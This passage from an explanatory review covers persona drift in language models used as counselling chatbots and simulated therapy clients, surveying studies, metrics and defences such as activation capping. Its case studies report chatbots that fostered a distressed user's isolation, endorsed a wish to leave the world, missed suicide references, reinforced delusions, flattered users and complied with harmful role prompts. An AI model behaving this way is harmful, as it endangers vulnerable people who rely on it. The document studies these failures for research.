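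Part of the axis exists before post-training. The researchers steered the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 along it and had them complete sentence openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more descriptions of supportive and professional work, including therapy, and fewer of religious callings. Much of the Assistant's character appears to come from helpful humans in the training text, and the idea of being an AI appears to come later.

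### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, the user's emotional difficulties, or the nature of AI. For each of these four domains, the researchers wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, making 100 conversations per domain. One profile in the therapy domain was a perfectionist graduate student who used a chatbot late at night, when no therapist was available. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on the habits of one simulated user.

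The models mostly stayed within their usual Assistant range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones, and Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for a particular literary voice.

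The researchers grouped user messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the lowest and highest positions. Low positions followed emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature or describe its experience, and requests to write in a specific voice. High positions followed practical questions, technical questions, requests for editing and tasks with a clear end. A counselling session can contain both kinds of message. Dana, the bereaved client in earlier examples, might ask for a checklist for getting to sleep, a practical request like those that keep a model in its Assistant persona. She might also describe how her hands shook at her brother's grave, an emotional disclosure like those that move the model away from that persona.

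The simulated users differed from typical clients because they were told that the purpose was to evoke interesting persona behaviour, and that they should write no more than about two sentences at a time and not be polite. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but a real client may be less persistent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that emotional conversations can shift a model's persona than of how far an ordinary client would shift it.

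### The latest message or the accumulated history

Coding conversations of similar length caused little drift, which counts against length alone as the explanation. Fading attention to the system prompt cannot explain these results, because the models tested had no system prompt.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, then used regression to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the response's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before.

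A little algebra shows why the second figure could be so low. Suppose the position after turn t, Pₜ, depends only on the latest message, mₜ, plus some random variation, eₜ:

Pₜ = f(mₜ) + eₜ

The change since the previous turn is then

Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ = f(mₜ) − f(mₜ₋₁) + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

Two consecutive messages in one conversation usually resemble each other, so the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving mostly random variation. An R² of 0.10 is therefore compatible with the researchers' conclusion, but also with steady decay, in which the model moves by about the same amount each turn whatever the user writes.

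The higher figures support the explanation based on the latest message, but less strongly than they appear to. The analysis combined messages from all four domains, so a regression could do well largely by distinguishing coding from therapy. Messages can also indicate how far a conversation has gone, because people tend to disclose more as it continues. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on what came before it. Comparing the two explanations more directly would require tests in which they predict different results.

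| Test | Prediction if drift accumulates | Prediction if the latest message decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question after a short and a long conversation | The answer after the long one is further from the persona | The answers are equally close |
| Compare conversations of equal length on different subjects | Drift is similar | Drift depends on the subject |
| Follow an emotional conversation with a practical question | The model returns slowly or not at all | The model returns at once |

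In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the first test using real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy after recording the answer. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The drift gap was the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

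For one session of 1,242 user turns, the average gap between answers given after the real session and after filler of the same length was 0.72 points. The model said it had no preference after filler, but chose Python after the real session. Of 23 models tested on this session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on questions related to coding. The final question was the same in both conditions, as was the length, so the earlier content must have made the difference. Drift was often present at the earliest point that Ding and colleagues measured, rather than building up steadily. Real text in shuffled order, or from an unrelated session, had a similar effect, so the cause was not the particular history of one session.

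These findings qualify the idea that coding keeps a model stable, but they do not contradict it. Lu and colleagues measured the models while they were answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked a personal question after the coding. Similarly, a counselling chatbot could seem stable during an hour of worksheets and exercises. If the client then asks whether it cares about her, it might answer differently than it would at the start of a new conversation.

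In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested assigned characters over much longer conversations, of more than 100 rounds. They gave seven models eight fictional characters, including a vampire and a sitcom manager. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In the rest, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and put the same test questions to the model at each point.

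As the dialogues got longer, the models became worse at showing knowledge of the character, keeping its style and staying in role, especially when the dialogues were about ordinary tasks. The context limit cannot explain this decline, because every dialogue fitted comfortably within it. The characters' measured personality traits also moved closer over the dialogue to those of the same model without an assigned character. Since the effect of length depends on the topic, a simulated client whom a trainee asks about her life may stay in character longer than a counsellor persona that has to produce one coping plan after another.

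Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models assigned a character gradually returned towards their default persona, while Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from that default under emotional pressure. A chatbot assigned the role of a grief counsellor could show both effects at once, but neither experiment tested this. Returning towards the default can make a model safer. In the first study, models playing fictional characters initially complied with more unsafe requests than the same models without a character, but refused more of them as the dialogues continued.

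There is less evidence on the third test. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, an adversarial role prompt initially moved Qwen far from the Assistant, and ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the Assistant range. Qwen had complied with earlier harmful requests, but after this recovery it refused a harmful request in half of repeated attempts. The recovery fits the view that messages determine the model's position, but it took several turns, which suggests that the conversation history also had some influence.

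### Where long conversations settle

If each turn added a little drift, a persona would keep moving for as long as the conversation lasted. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. Some of their models played customers of a shop or an airline with goals to pursue, which resembles the work of a simulated client. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens, q, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation history, p. They measured the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

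D = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

D is zero when the two models give every possible continuation, y, the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The researchers then related each turn's change in D to its current level:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + random variation

If b is negative, drift tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and it settles around −a/b. For example, if a is 4 and b is −0.2, the settling point is 20. Drift of 25 would fall by 1 on average at the next turn, and drift of 15 would rise by 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, Dongre and colleagues estimated a settling point of 20.4, which fell to 17.6 when they inserted reminders of the goal.

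A negative b is weaker evidence than it seems, because if random variation makes D unusually high at one turn, D will probably be lower at the next even if nothing is pulling the model back. The conversations were also too short, at about ten turns or fewer, to rule out slower drift. But the measured divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band, and *AMEL* (2026) found something similar in a different task. It placed a yes-or-no judgement after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier ones, most of which had gone the same way, and the resulting bias did not keep growing with the number of turns. Even if drift levels off, it could do so at a point where a counselling chatbot is already giving harmful replies.

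*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* tested whether where a conversation settles depends on the model. Models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. When copies of one model debated each other, the conversations began similarly but gradually separated into regions characteristic of the model. The paper calls these regions attractors, a mathematical term for states to which a system keeps returning. The pattern remained when the debaters had neutral roles, and when the researchers repeated selected debates, these ended in similar regions.

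The paper also reports a separation score above 1 for every model, but this adds little to the stronger evidence from the repeated runs that the regions are real. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints. The result is always more than 1 unless the other model's endpoints have no spread and the two models have the same average endpoint. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

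When different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. *Attractor States* also recounts a more extreme case from Anthropic in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to largely symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than its partner had used.

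These interactions complicate any test in which a simulated client talks to a chatbot counsellor. A client who becomes calmer over 20 turns may have responded to good counselling, or may have adopted the counsellor model's manner. Li and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. As Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out, both speakers were language models, so the effect of conversation length was mixed with the effect of the partner. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by using three different simulated users, but they included no human users.

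### A distressed user and activation capping

Drift matters most when it changes how a model responds to someone at risk. In a case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user in emotional distress became increasingly attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model at first described itself as a tool for answering questions. Later it claimed to have a special relationship with the user, who then no longer wanted to talk to anyone else. Its position on the Assistant Axis fell slowly throughout the conversation. When the user wrote of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea and did not treat it as an emergency.

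Qwen behaved similarly with a simulated user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It promised to be there forever, supported the user's withdrawal from other people, and missed a possible reference to suicide. Lu and colleagues created these conversations to explore what could go wrong, so they do not show how often such failures occur. A single transcript also cannot show that movement along the axis caused the harmful replies, because what the user wrote may have caused both.

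In a broader test, the researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an innocuous question, and then asked a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only influence, since an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. A patient, questioning counsellor could therefore lie some way from the Assistant without being dangerous.

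To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes activations only when they fall below a chosen position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed on that axis. Suppose a layer has two activations, h = (2, 5), with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. The position on the axis is 2, which is 1 below the limit, so the formula adds 1 in the direction of v and h becomes (3, 5). The second number stays the same because v is 0 there. If h were (4, 5), the position would be above the limit and nothing would change.

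Lu and colleagues applied the formula at every token and at several neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded responses, which is roughly the default Assistant's usual position. When they replayed the two distressed users' messages with capping, both models still offered support but also encouraged contact with other people. Llama recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. But the users' messages were fixed in advance, so the replays cannot show how a person would have responded to the changed replies. The researchers do not present those replies as the best way to handle a crisis.

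They found that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They measured this reduction on role prompts designed to make models misbehave, not on counselling conversations. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction from 80% would still leave about a third of the prompts producing harmful replies. The researchers also chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the method may work less well on new prompts.

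In counselling, whether capping helps would depend on the persona. It suits a general chatbot that should remain the Assistant while comforting someone. But a simulated client is supposed to be unlike the Assistant, and capping could make her more balanced and helpful than the client in the case description. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which a counselling company does not have if it uses a commercial model over the internet.

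### Conversations that reinforce delusions

In another case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first. As the user pushed back, it moved away from the Assistant persona and eventually assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, even though the user had mentioned that their relatives were worried.

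*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots provided their chat histories, from which the researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages. They gave a model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then continued with the original transcript, so the model's own replies never became part of the conversation. The test therefore measures how a model responds when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong, not how it would have behaved from the beginning.

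Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings and discouraging self-harm. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 77.9% of the time.

To study the effect of length, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, so the researchers adjusted for how often each behaviour had already occurred. After this adjustment, every 100 more messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and that of relationship-related behaviour, such as romantic talk, by about 6. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common.

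These figures support an effect of earlier messages, because the latest message was the same at every length. They do not separate the effect of length from that of content, because the additional messages came from the same troubled conversations and the adjustment covers only earlier instances of the same behaviour. A comparison with neutral text of equal length, like the one in *ContextEcho*, would help to separate the two. The analysis was also limited to conversations with enough earlier messages, and the 18 participants may not represent other users.

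Newer models generally did better, but not consistently. On the standard excerpts, delusion-related behaviour appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's, averaged across the behaviours in that category. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the larger one did worse than the smaller. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers selected excerpts in which the original chatbot had misbehaved. That selection also explains part of any apparent improvement on the original chatbot. The rate was 86.2% in the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, but 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again.

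The test did not measure distance from a persona, so an increase in these behaviours does not by itself measure persona drift. Some replies do suggest a change of role. In one conversation about AI sentience, the larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but then treated itself as alive within a story it was telling with the user, who may not have regarded it as a story.

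### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. This can look like drift, especially when a chatbot supports a delusion, but a model can be sycophantic from its first reply. If Dana begins a conversation by writing that she has decided never to see her parents again and the chatbot praises her decision, it has not drifted. Post-training may have taught it to respond this way, since people often prefer replies that agree with them.

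A model can also drift without agreeing more. A chatbot that begins to address Dana as its closest companion has left its Assistant persona, even if it still disagrees with her about her parents. A simulated client who is supposed to resist advice, by contrast, drifts when she starts to accept it. Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may add to this kind of drift, because training rewards socially desirable responses, which a difficult client does not give.

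*DelusionEval* offers some evidence that sycophancy and delusion-related behaviour change differently. Additional messages increased delusion-related and relationship-related behaviour but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, delusion-related behaviour fell by about half, while sycophancy stayed at roughly 21%. But the categories overlap, because Moore and colleagues counted endorsing a delusion as delusion-related, and endorsing a delusion is also a way of agreeing with the user. Their results therefore do not show that every kind of agreement stays constant in long conversations.

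Counting agreeable replies is therefore a poor way to measure drift. To tell whether the chatbot had drifted when it praised Dana's decision, an evaluator would need to know how it would have answered the same message at the start of the conversation.

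## Measuring whether a persona holds

An evaluator who cannot measure persona drift from a model's activations has to judge it from the model's words. This is easiest when the model plays a simulated client, because a developer has written the client's description. If the developer described a depressed woman who sleeps badly and distrusts doctors, the evaluator can check everything the model says against that description.

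### Why simulated clients recover too quickly

Simulated clients often recover implausibly fast. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes patients who tend to be "cured" after a few turns. The model begins as a clinically depressed person and soon sounds as if it is thriving.

*PatientAct* (2026) lists similar behaviour among the signs of an artificial client. The signs include resolving a core problem within one session, repeating the therapist's terms back, and being unrealistically articulate about one's own psychology. It gives this list to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

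Abdulhai and colleagues blame post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards helpful and harmless responses, which often pushes models towards a cheerful manner that does not suit a depressed or disagreeable character. Luo and Laban (2026) add in *SPASM* that models are rarely post-trained to act as realistic users, who ask for things, push back and stay within a limited role. A model playing a client may therefore go back to behaving like an assistant.

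Neither paper tests this by comparing the same simulated client before and after post-training. The closest evidence comes from Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They gave 1,652 requests for advice to each of several versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training. The share of replies that mainly comforted and supported the writer rose from 26.9% for the pretrained version to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% for the finished model. These models were giving advice, not playing clients, but the results show post-training shifting a model's manner towards reassurance.

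### Three consistency scores

Abdulhai and colleagues had one model play a therapist and another play a patient, then scored the patient's lines in three ways, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. In the formulas below, J(x, y) is 1 if the judge rates text y as consistent with text x, and 0 if not.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the patient's lines that fit her written description, P. If she speaks T lines, r₁ to r_T, the score is

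C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

The judge checks each line without the conversation around it. If a client who hates crowds says "Oh, I just love crowds", the judge may miss the sarcasm and count a contradiction.

Line-to-line consistency leaves the description out and compares the patient with herself. It is the share of her lines, from the second onwards, that contradict none of her earlier ones:

C = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ)

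The minimum runs over all earlier lines i, so a conflict with any one of them reduces the result for line t to 0.

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the description, together with the correct answers, a₁ to a_K. The patient model answers the questions at each stage of the conversation. The score is the share of its answers that match:

C = (1/TK) × ΣΣ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

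Here âₜₖ is the patient's answer to question k after t lines. The experiments used five questions per patient.

Suppose a description says that Ruth has social anxiety and avoids crowds. In her first line, she says she shops late at night to have the supermarket to herself. In the second, she mentions her sister rang on Sunday. In the third, she says she loves a packed concert, and in the fourth, that she left a party because there were too many people.

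| Ruth's line | Fits the description? | Fits all her earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shops at night to avoid people | 1 | Not scored |
| 2. Her sister rang | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Loves a packed concert | 0 | 0 (contradicts line 1) |
| 4. Left a crowded party | 1 | 0 (contradicts line 3) |
| Score | 3/4 | 1/3 |

Ruth's one out-of-character line lowers the first score by a quarter and the second by two thirds, because her return to character in line 4 counts as another contradiction. If she had said she loved crowds in all four lines, she would have scored 0/4 against the description and 3/3 against her own earlier lines. If she answered two questions after each line and got only one wrong, after line 3, her question-and-answer score would be 7/8.

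### Scores for simulated patients

Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 100 patient descriptions covering problems such as depression, grief and anxiety. They tested three small open models in conversations of 10 to 60 lines, and later two larger models on a sample of 30 conversations.

| Model playing the patient | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
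| Gemma 2 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.639 | 0.891 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.459 | 0.892 | 0.767 |

About a third of Gemma's lines did not fit the patient's description, yet hardly any contradicted what the patient had said earlier. A patient who turns cheerful early and stays cheerful would produce this pattern, because lines that depart from the description in the same way agree with each other. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar trend in Llama and Mistral, which fitted their descriptions less well as conversations got longer, while their line-to-line consistency scores rose. A test that checks only for self-contradiction could therefore give a high score to a patient who no longer fits the description.

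Some of Gemma's gap may come from the judge's instructions. For the line-to-line score, the judge had to find a clear conflict between two statements, but for the prompt-to-line score it could also reject a line whose intention did not match the description, which made lines easier to reject. Repetition can also raise the line-to-line score. In one published sample conversation, which is small talk rather than therapy, two characters repeat almost the same sentence about the parks of Duluth. One of them is supposed to live in West Virginia, so her lines contradict her description but not each other.

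The larger models did no better at playing patients, although their consistency with their descriptions scored between 0.94 and 0.99 when they played students or made small talk. They can evidently keep to a written character, so the problem is with this kind of character or with how the judge scores it. A problem with the character would fit the post-training explanation, since a cheerful manner conflicts far more with a description of depression than with a description of a keen student.

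### Whether people agree with the judge

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited thirty people online to rate the consistency of lines on a scale of 1 to 6, and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. For simulated patients, the judge's verdicts matched the human ratings 88.18% of the time on prompt-to-line consistency, 89.77% on line-to-line and 78.18% on question-and-answer. The human raters agreed with one another 74.93% of the time on these patients.

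If most lines are consistent, raters will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the human raters was 0.453 for the prompt-to-line score on patients. Among the human raters, it was 0.259 on patient lines.

The paper gives two different sets of overall averages.

| Average over all tasks | In the tables | In the text |
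|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans: agreement | 80.03% | 76.73% |
| Judge and humans: kappa | 0.552 | 0.400 |
| Humans with each other: agreement | 72.91% | 69.16% |
| Humans with each other: kappa | 0.303 | 0.063 |

In both sets, the judge agrees with the human raters more than the raters agree with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as support for using the judge. But human raters with a kappa of 0.303 are a weak standard, and a kappa of 0.063 would mean they agreed hardly more than expected by chance. The raters were also members of the public, who might not know how a particular disorder usually appears.

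The published examples include some doubtful verdicts. One patient, Alex, has imposter syndrome and attributes his successes to luck. He tells the therapist that he feels he is living on borrowed time and that one wrong move will bring everything down. The judge marked this as out of character, reasoning that Alex should doubt himself rather than fear failure. A clinician would probably disagree, since fear of being found out is typical of imposter syndrome. The judge also rejected two other plausible lines, and Alex scored 0.4.

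A student in a sample from the teaching task also scored 0.4, although the judge's explanations described all five of the student's lines as fitting the description. The judge was supposed to answer "yes" when a line contradicted the description, but it answered "yes" three times after explaining that there was no contradiction. A few examples cannot establish how common such errors are, but they show that a low score can result from the judge's errors as well as the patient's inconsistency.

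### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues also used the prompt-to-line score as a reward for training. Llama 3.1 8B played the patient in whole conversations, the judge scored each of its lines, and proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, made the model more likely to produce the kinds of line that scored well. The patient's average score rose from 0.657 to 0.904, meaning that the share of lines the judge considered out of character fell from about 34% to 10%. In conversations of 60 lines, the trained model scored 0.877, compared with 0.571 for the original.

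Two simpler methods made the patient less consistent. Supervised fine-tuning on the generated conversations lowered the score to 0.561, and a method that learns from lines labelled as desirable or undesirable lowered it to 0.339. Further training on patient dialogues is therefore not enough by itself to produce the reinforcement learning result.

The reported gain uses the same kind of score that the model was trained to maximise, so some of it may come from learning what the judge model scores highly. A simulated patient that mentions a symptom in every line would score well without being realistic. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate ten of the trained model's patient conversations on other qualities, and these scored 85% for clarity but only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. A patient can therefore score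 0.904 for consistency and still be a poor conversational partner. The paper gives no such ratings for the original model, so training may not have caused these weaknesses.

### Comparing answers with an earlier answer

Luo and Laban measure drift without asking a judge whether the client is in character. Before a conversation starts, they ask the simulated client what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. They repeat the questions during the conversation, using a separate copy of the model so that the answers do not affect what happens next. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and drift is the distance between the original answer, A₀, and the later one, Aₜ:

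Drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a client whose answer keeps its meaning has a drift near 0. If the cosine falls to 0.8, drift is 0.2.

This method takes little compute and avoids errors in a judge's reasoning, but it does not show what has changed. A client who used to cope by drinking could later say that she now goes for walks, or that she drinks more than before. Both answers might be equally far from the original, though only the first resembles an unexplained cure. Drift is also measured from the model's own first answer, so a model that kept repeating a first answer that did not suit the character would have a drift of zero.

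SPASM uses the measure to test a possible remedy for drift. When two chat models talk to each other, each reads a transcript that labels messages as coming from a user or an assistant. If the labels do not match a model's role, the model may treat its partner's words as its own and continue in the wrong role. Luo and Laban relabelled the transcript for each model so that its messages were always marked as its own.

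The comparison of the two kinds of transcript used 50 personas, with three conversations each. In conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, relabelling reduced drift on all three questions, with the largest reduction (0.042) on coping with stress. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the answers about motivation did not reliably improve.

Relabelling the transcripts had a much larger effect on "echoing", in which a speaker takes on the partner's role, as when a client begins to counsel the counsellor. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary transcripts, depending on which models were talking, and in none with relabelled transcripts. Some apparent persona failures may therefore come from how a developer formats the conversation rather than from training the model to be cheerful.

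An LLM judge still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, although 97.4% of its flags had been correct in a sample of the ordinary ones. The rate at which a judge flags a failure can therefore be badly misleading once that failure has disappeared, even if the rate is useful when the failure is common.

### Asking questions at saved points in a session

The ContextEcho benchmark, which Ding and colleagues used for the coding sessions described in the previous section, also runs its questions on copies of a session saved at several points. Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues' scores and SPASM's distance, it controls for session length by comparing each answer with one given after filler text.

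The benchmark has 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and view of itself as a coder. The finding that 17 of 23 models had a drift gap of at least 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 3, is based on only the five coding questions. On the full set, 22 of the 23 models had smaller gaps.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, their main judge gave an average gap of 0.165. Among judges from five model families, some gave a positive average and others a negative one, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. Their rankings of the models by drift were more consistent. For example, all of them placed GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.8. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much any one model has drifted.

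Newer models still differ widely. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, close to zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1. Ding and colleagues also found that one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI without preferences and demonstrated a plain answer.

These figures describe the default Assistant persona after coding, so they are not estimates for simulated clients. A developer could still apply the method to a simulated client by saving a practice session after 10, 20 and 30 turns and asking each copy how the client has been sleeping. The developer would need to choose the comparison text carefully, because meaningless filler does not resemble a session in which a counsellor has been kind but has not yet helped.

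Asking the model directly about its persona can miss inconsistencies, even when saved copies are used. In both SPASM and Abdulhai and colleagues' question-and-answer test, the model has its description available when it answers, so it can answer correctly even if its ordinary lines no longer fit that description. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of simulated people with ADHD in which self-reports stayed stable while observers' ratings of consistency declined.

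### Testing a client with awkward messages

Trainees do not always behave like the polite therapist models in these experiments. The test set for VirCo, a virtual client for German-speaking students of online counselling, includes bad counselling. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) based the tests in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* on seven characters that domain experts wrote from email counselling sessions and forum posts. One character, Lina, has stopped smoking cannabis, but her husband still smokes it.

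Each of the 164 test cases gives the model an existing conversation and a new message from the counsellor:

| What the case tests | Cases | Examples of the counsellor's message |
|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 65 | Questions that the character description answers, and others that it leaves open |
| Coherence with the conversation | 45 | A repeated question, or a request to explain the last answer |
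| Unexpected input | 54 | A general knowledge question, rudeness, unethical advice, garbled text |

Questions that the description does not answer are especially useful because a simulated client has to invent some of its history. The raters had to accept an invented detail, rather than count it as a hallucination, if it extended the character in a meaningful and realistic way.

Three human raters judged between 80% and 90% of replies by Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, to be fully consistent with the persona. GPT-4, given essentially the same instructions, accepted only 66% and rejected 24% outright, whereas the human raters rejected 1% to 9%. Most of the replies GPT-4 rejected were responses to the unexpected messages, and it usually justified the rejection by criticising the counsellor. For example, when the counsellor recommended locking a teenager in his room, GPT-4 marked down the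 client's reply because the advice was unethical. On an earlier test set without such messages, GPT-4 and the human raters had largely agreed.

Agreement among the human raters was also weak by one measure. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.28 for persona consistency. The raters mostly agreed on which replies fitted well, but often disagreed about the few that did not, which are the ones a developer most needs to identify. Some of the weaker replies were in character but too flat. When a counsellor told a client to leave the chat if it wasn't helping, the client thanked the counsellor for the help, which all the raters thought lacked emotion.

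Agreement was higher (alpha of about 0.60) when raters saw several models' replies to the same message side by side, sorted them by how well they fitted, and ranked them. Vicuna ranked above several smaller models adapted to German. Comparing replies may be easier than judging one alone, but such a ranking cannot show whether even the best reply is good enough for training.

Each test case requires only one reply, so the results show how well a client withstands an awkward message, but not whether it drifts over a session. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that repeated provocation would do more damage.

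### Consistent but wrong

Haase and colleagues tested whether a simulated patient that stays stable is also accurate. They used five published eating disorder cases in which the real patient had completed the EDE-Q, a questionnaire that measures symptom severity from 0 to 6. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the case descriptions without the scores and answered the questionnaire as the patient. Each model did this about 50 times for each case and level of detail.

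For five of the six models, the answers hardly varied, with a standard deviation typically 2% to 4% of the average score. However, the models overstated the severity by an average of 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Their averages were close to the real score for the most severe case, a woman with bulimia whose real score was 5.25. For the mildest case, whose real score was 2.64, their averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

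Some error is unavoidable because a description cannot determine an exact score, but random errors would have fallen both above and below the true value. Haase and colleagues found that the models distinguished between patients by their behaviour, such as how strictly they dieted, but gave nearly all of them extreme scores for dissatisfaction with their bodies. Giving the models full life histories produced almost the same results as giving them a diagnosis and a few facts. The models seem to have portrayed a typical severe patient rather than the individual described.

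In a second experiment, five of the models talked for nine exchanges with a scripted partner who listened without giving advice. Self-reported symptoms worsened slightly in four of them, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, and none of the five recovered. This does not contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, whose patients were talking to a therapist, but it suggests that the direction of drift depends on the disorder, the model or the partner. A trainee who practised only on these stable patients would seldom meet a moderate case, and measuring change over time would not reveal that problem.

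### When a client should change

Therapy is supposed to change people, so a score that compares every line with a fixed description can fall because the client responded well to counselling. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective, and one of their examples illustrates this.

Henry is a persona of a construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks that talking about feelings is a waste of time. He puts the therapist off for four lines, but the therapist gently keeps asking what he is afraid of finding, and he admits that he fears people will discover he is less composed than he pretends to be. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because it showed vulnerability, and his score fell to 0.8. But the therapist model had been instructed to push past surface-level responses, so Henry lost points because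 the therapist succeeded. If he had kept joking, he would have scored 1.0, but a trainee would have learned from him that patient questioning doesn't work.

The judge could still have been right if the change came too soon. Four exchanges may be too few for such a guarded man, and the prompt-to-line score cannot account for this because the judge never sees what led up to the line. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) uses a coherence score that treats both sudden changes of attitude and rigid repetition as faults. Such a score would at least not favour the Henry who keeps joking, but someone still has to decide what counts as a sudden change.

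In *MASC*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to make that decision explicit. In their scheme, a client's background and personality should stay the same for the whole session, while emotion, readiness to change and way of responding, such as denying, hesitating or planning, may vary from turn to turn. Their benchmark covers 38 clients for motivational interviewing, a method that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing a habit.

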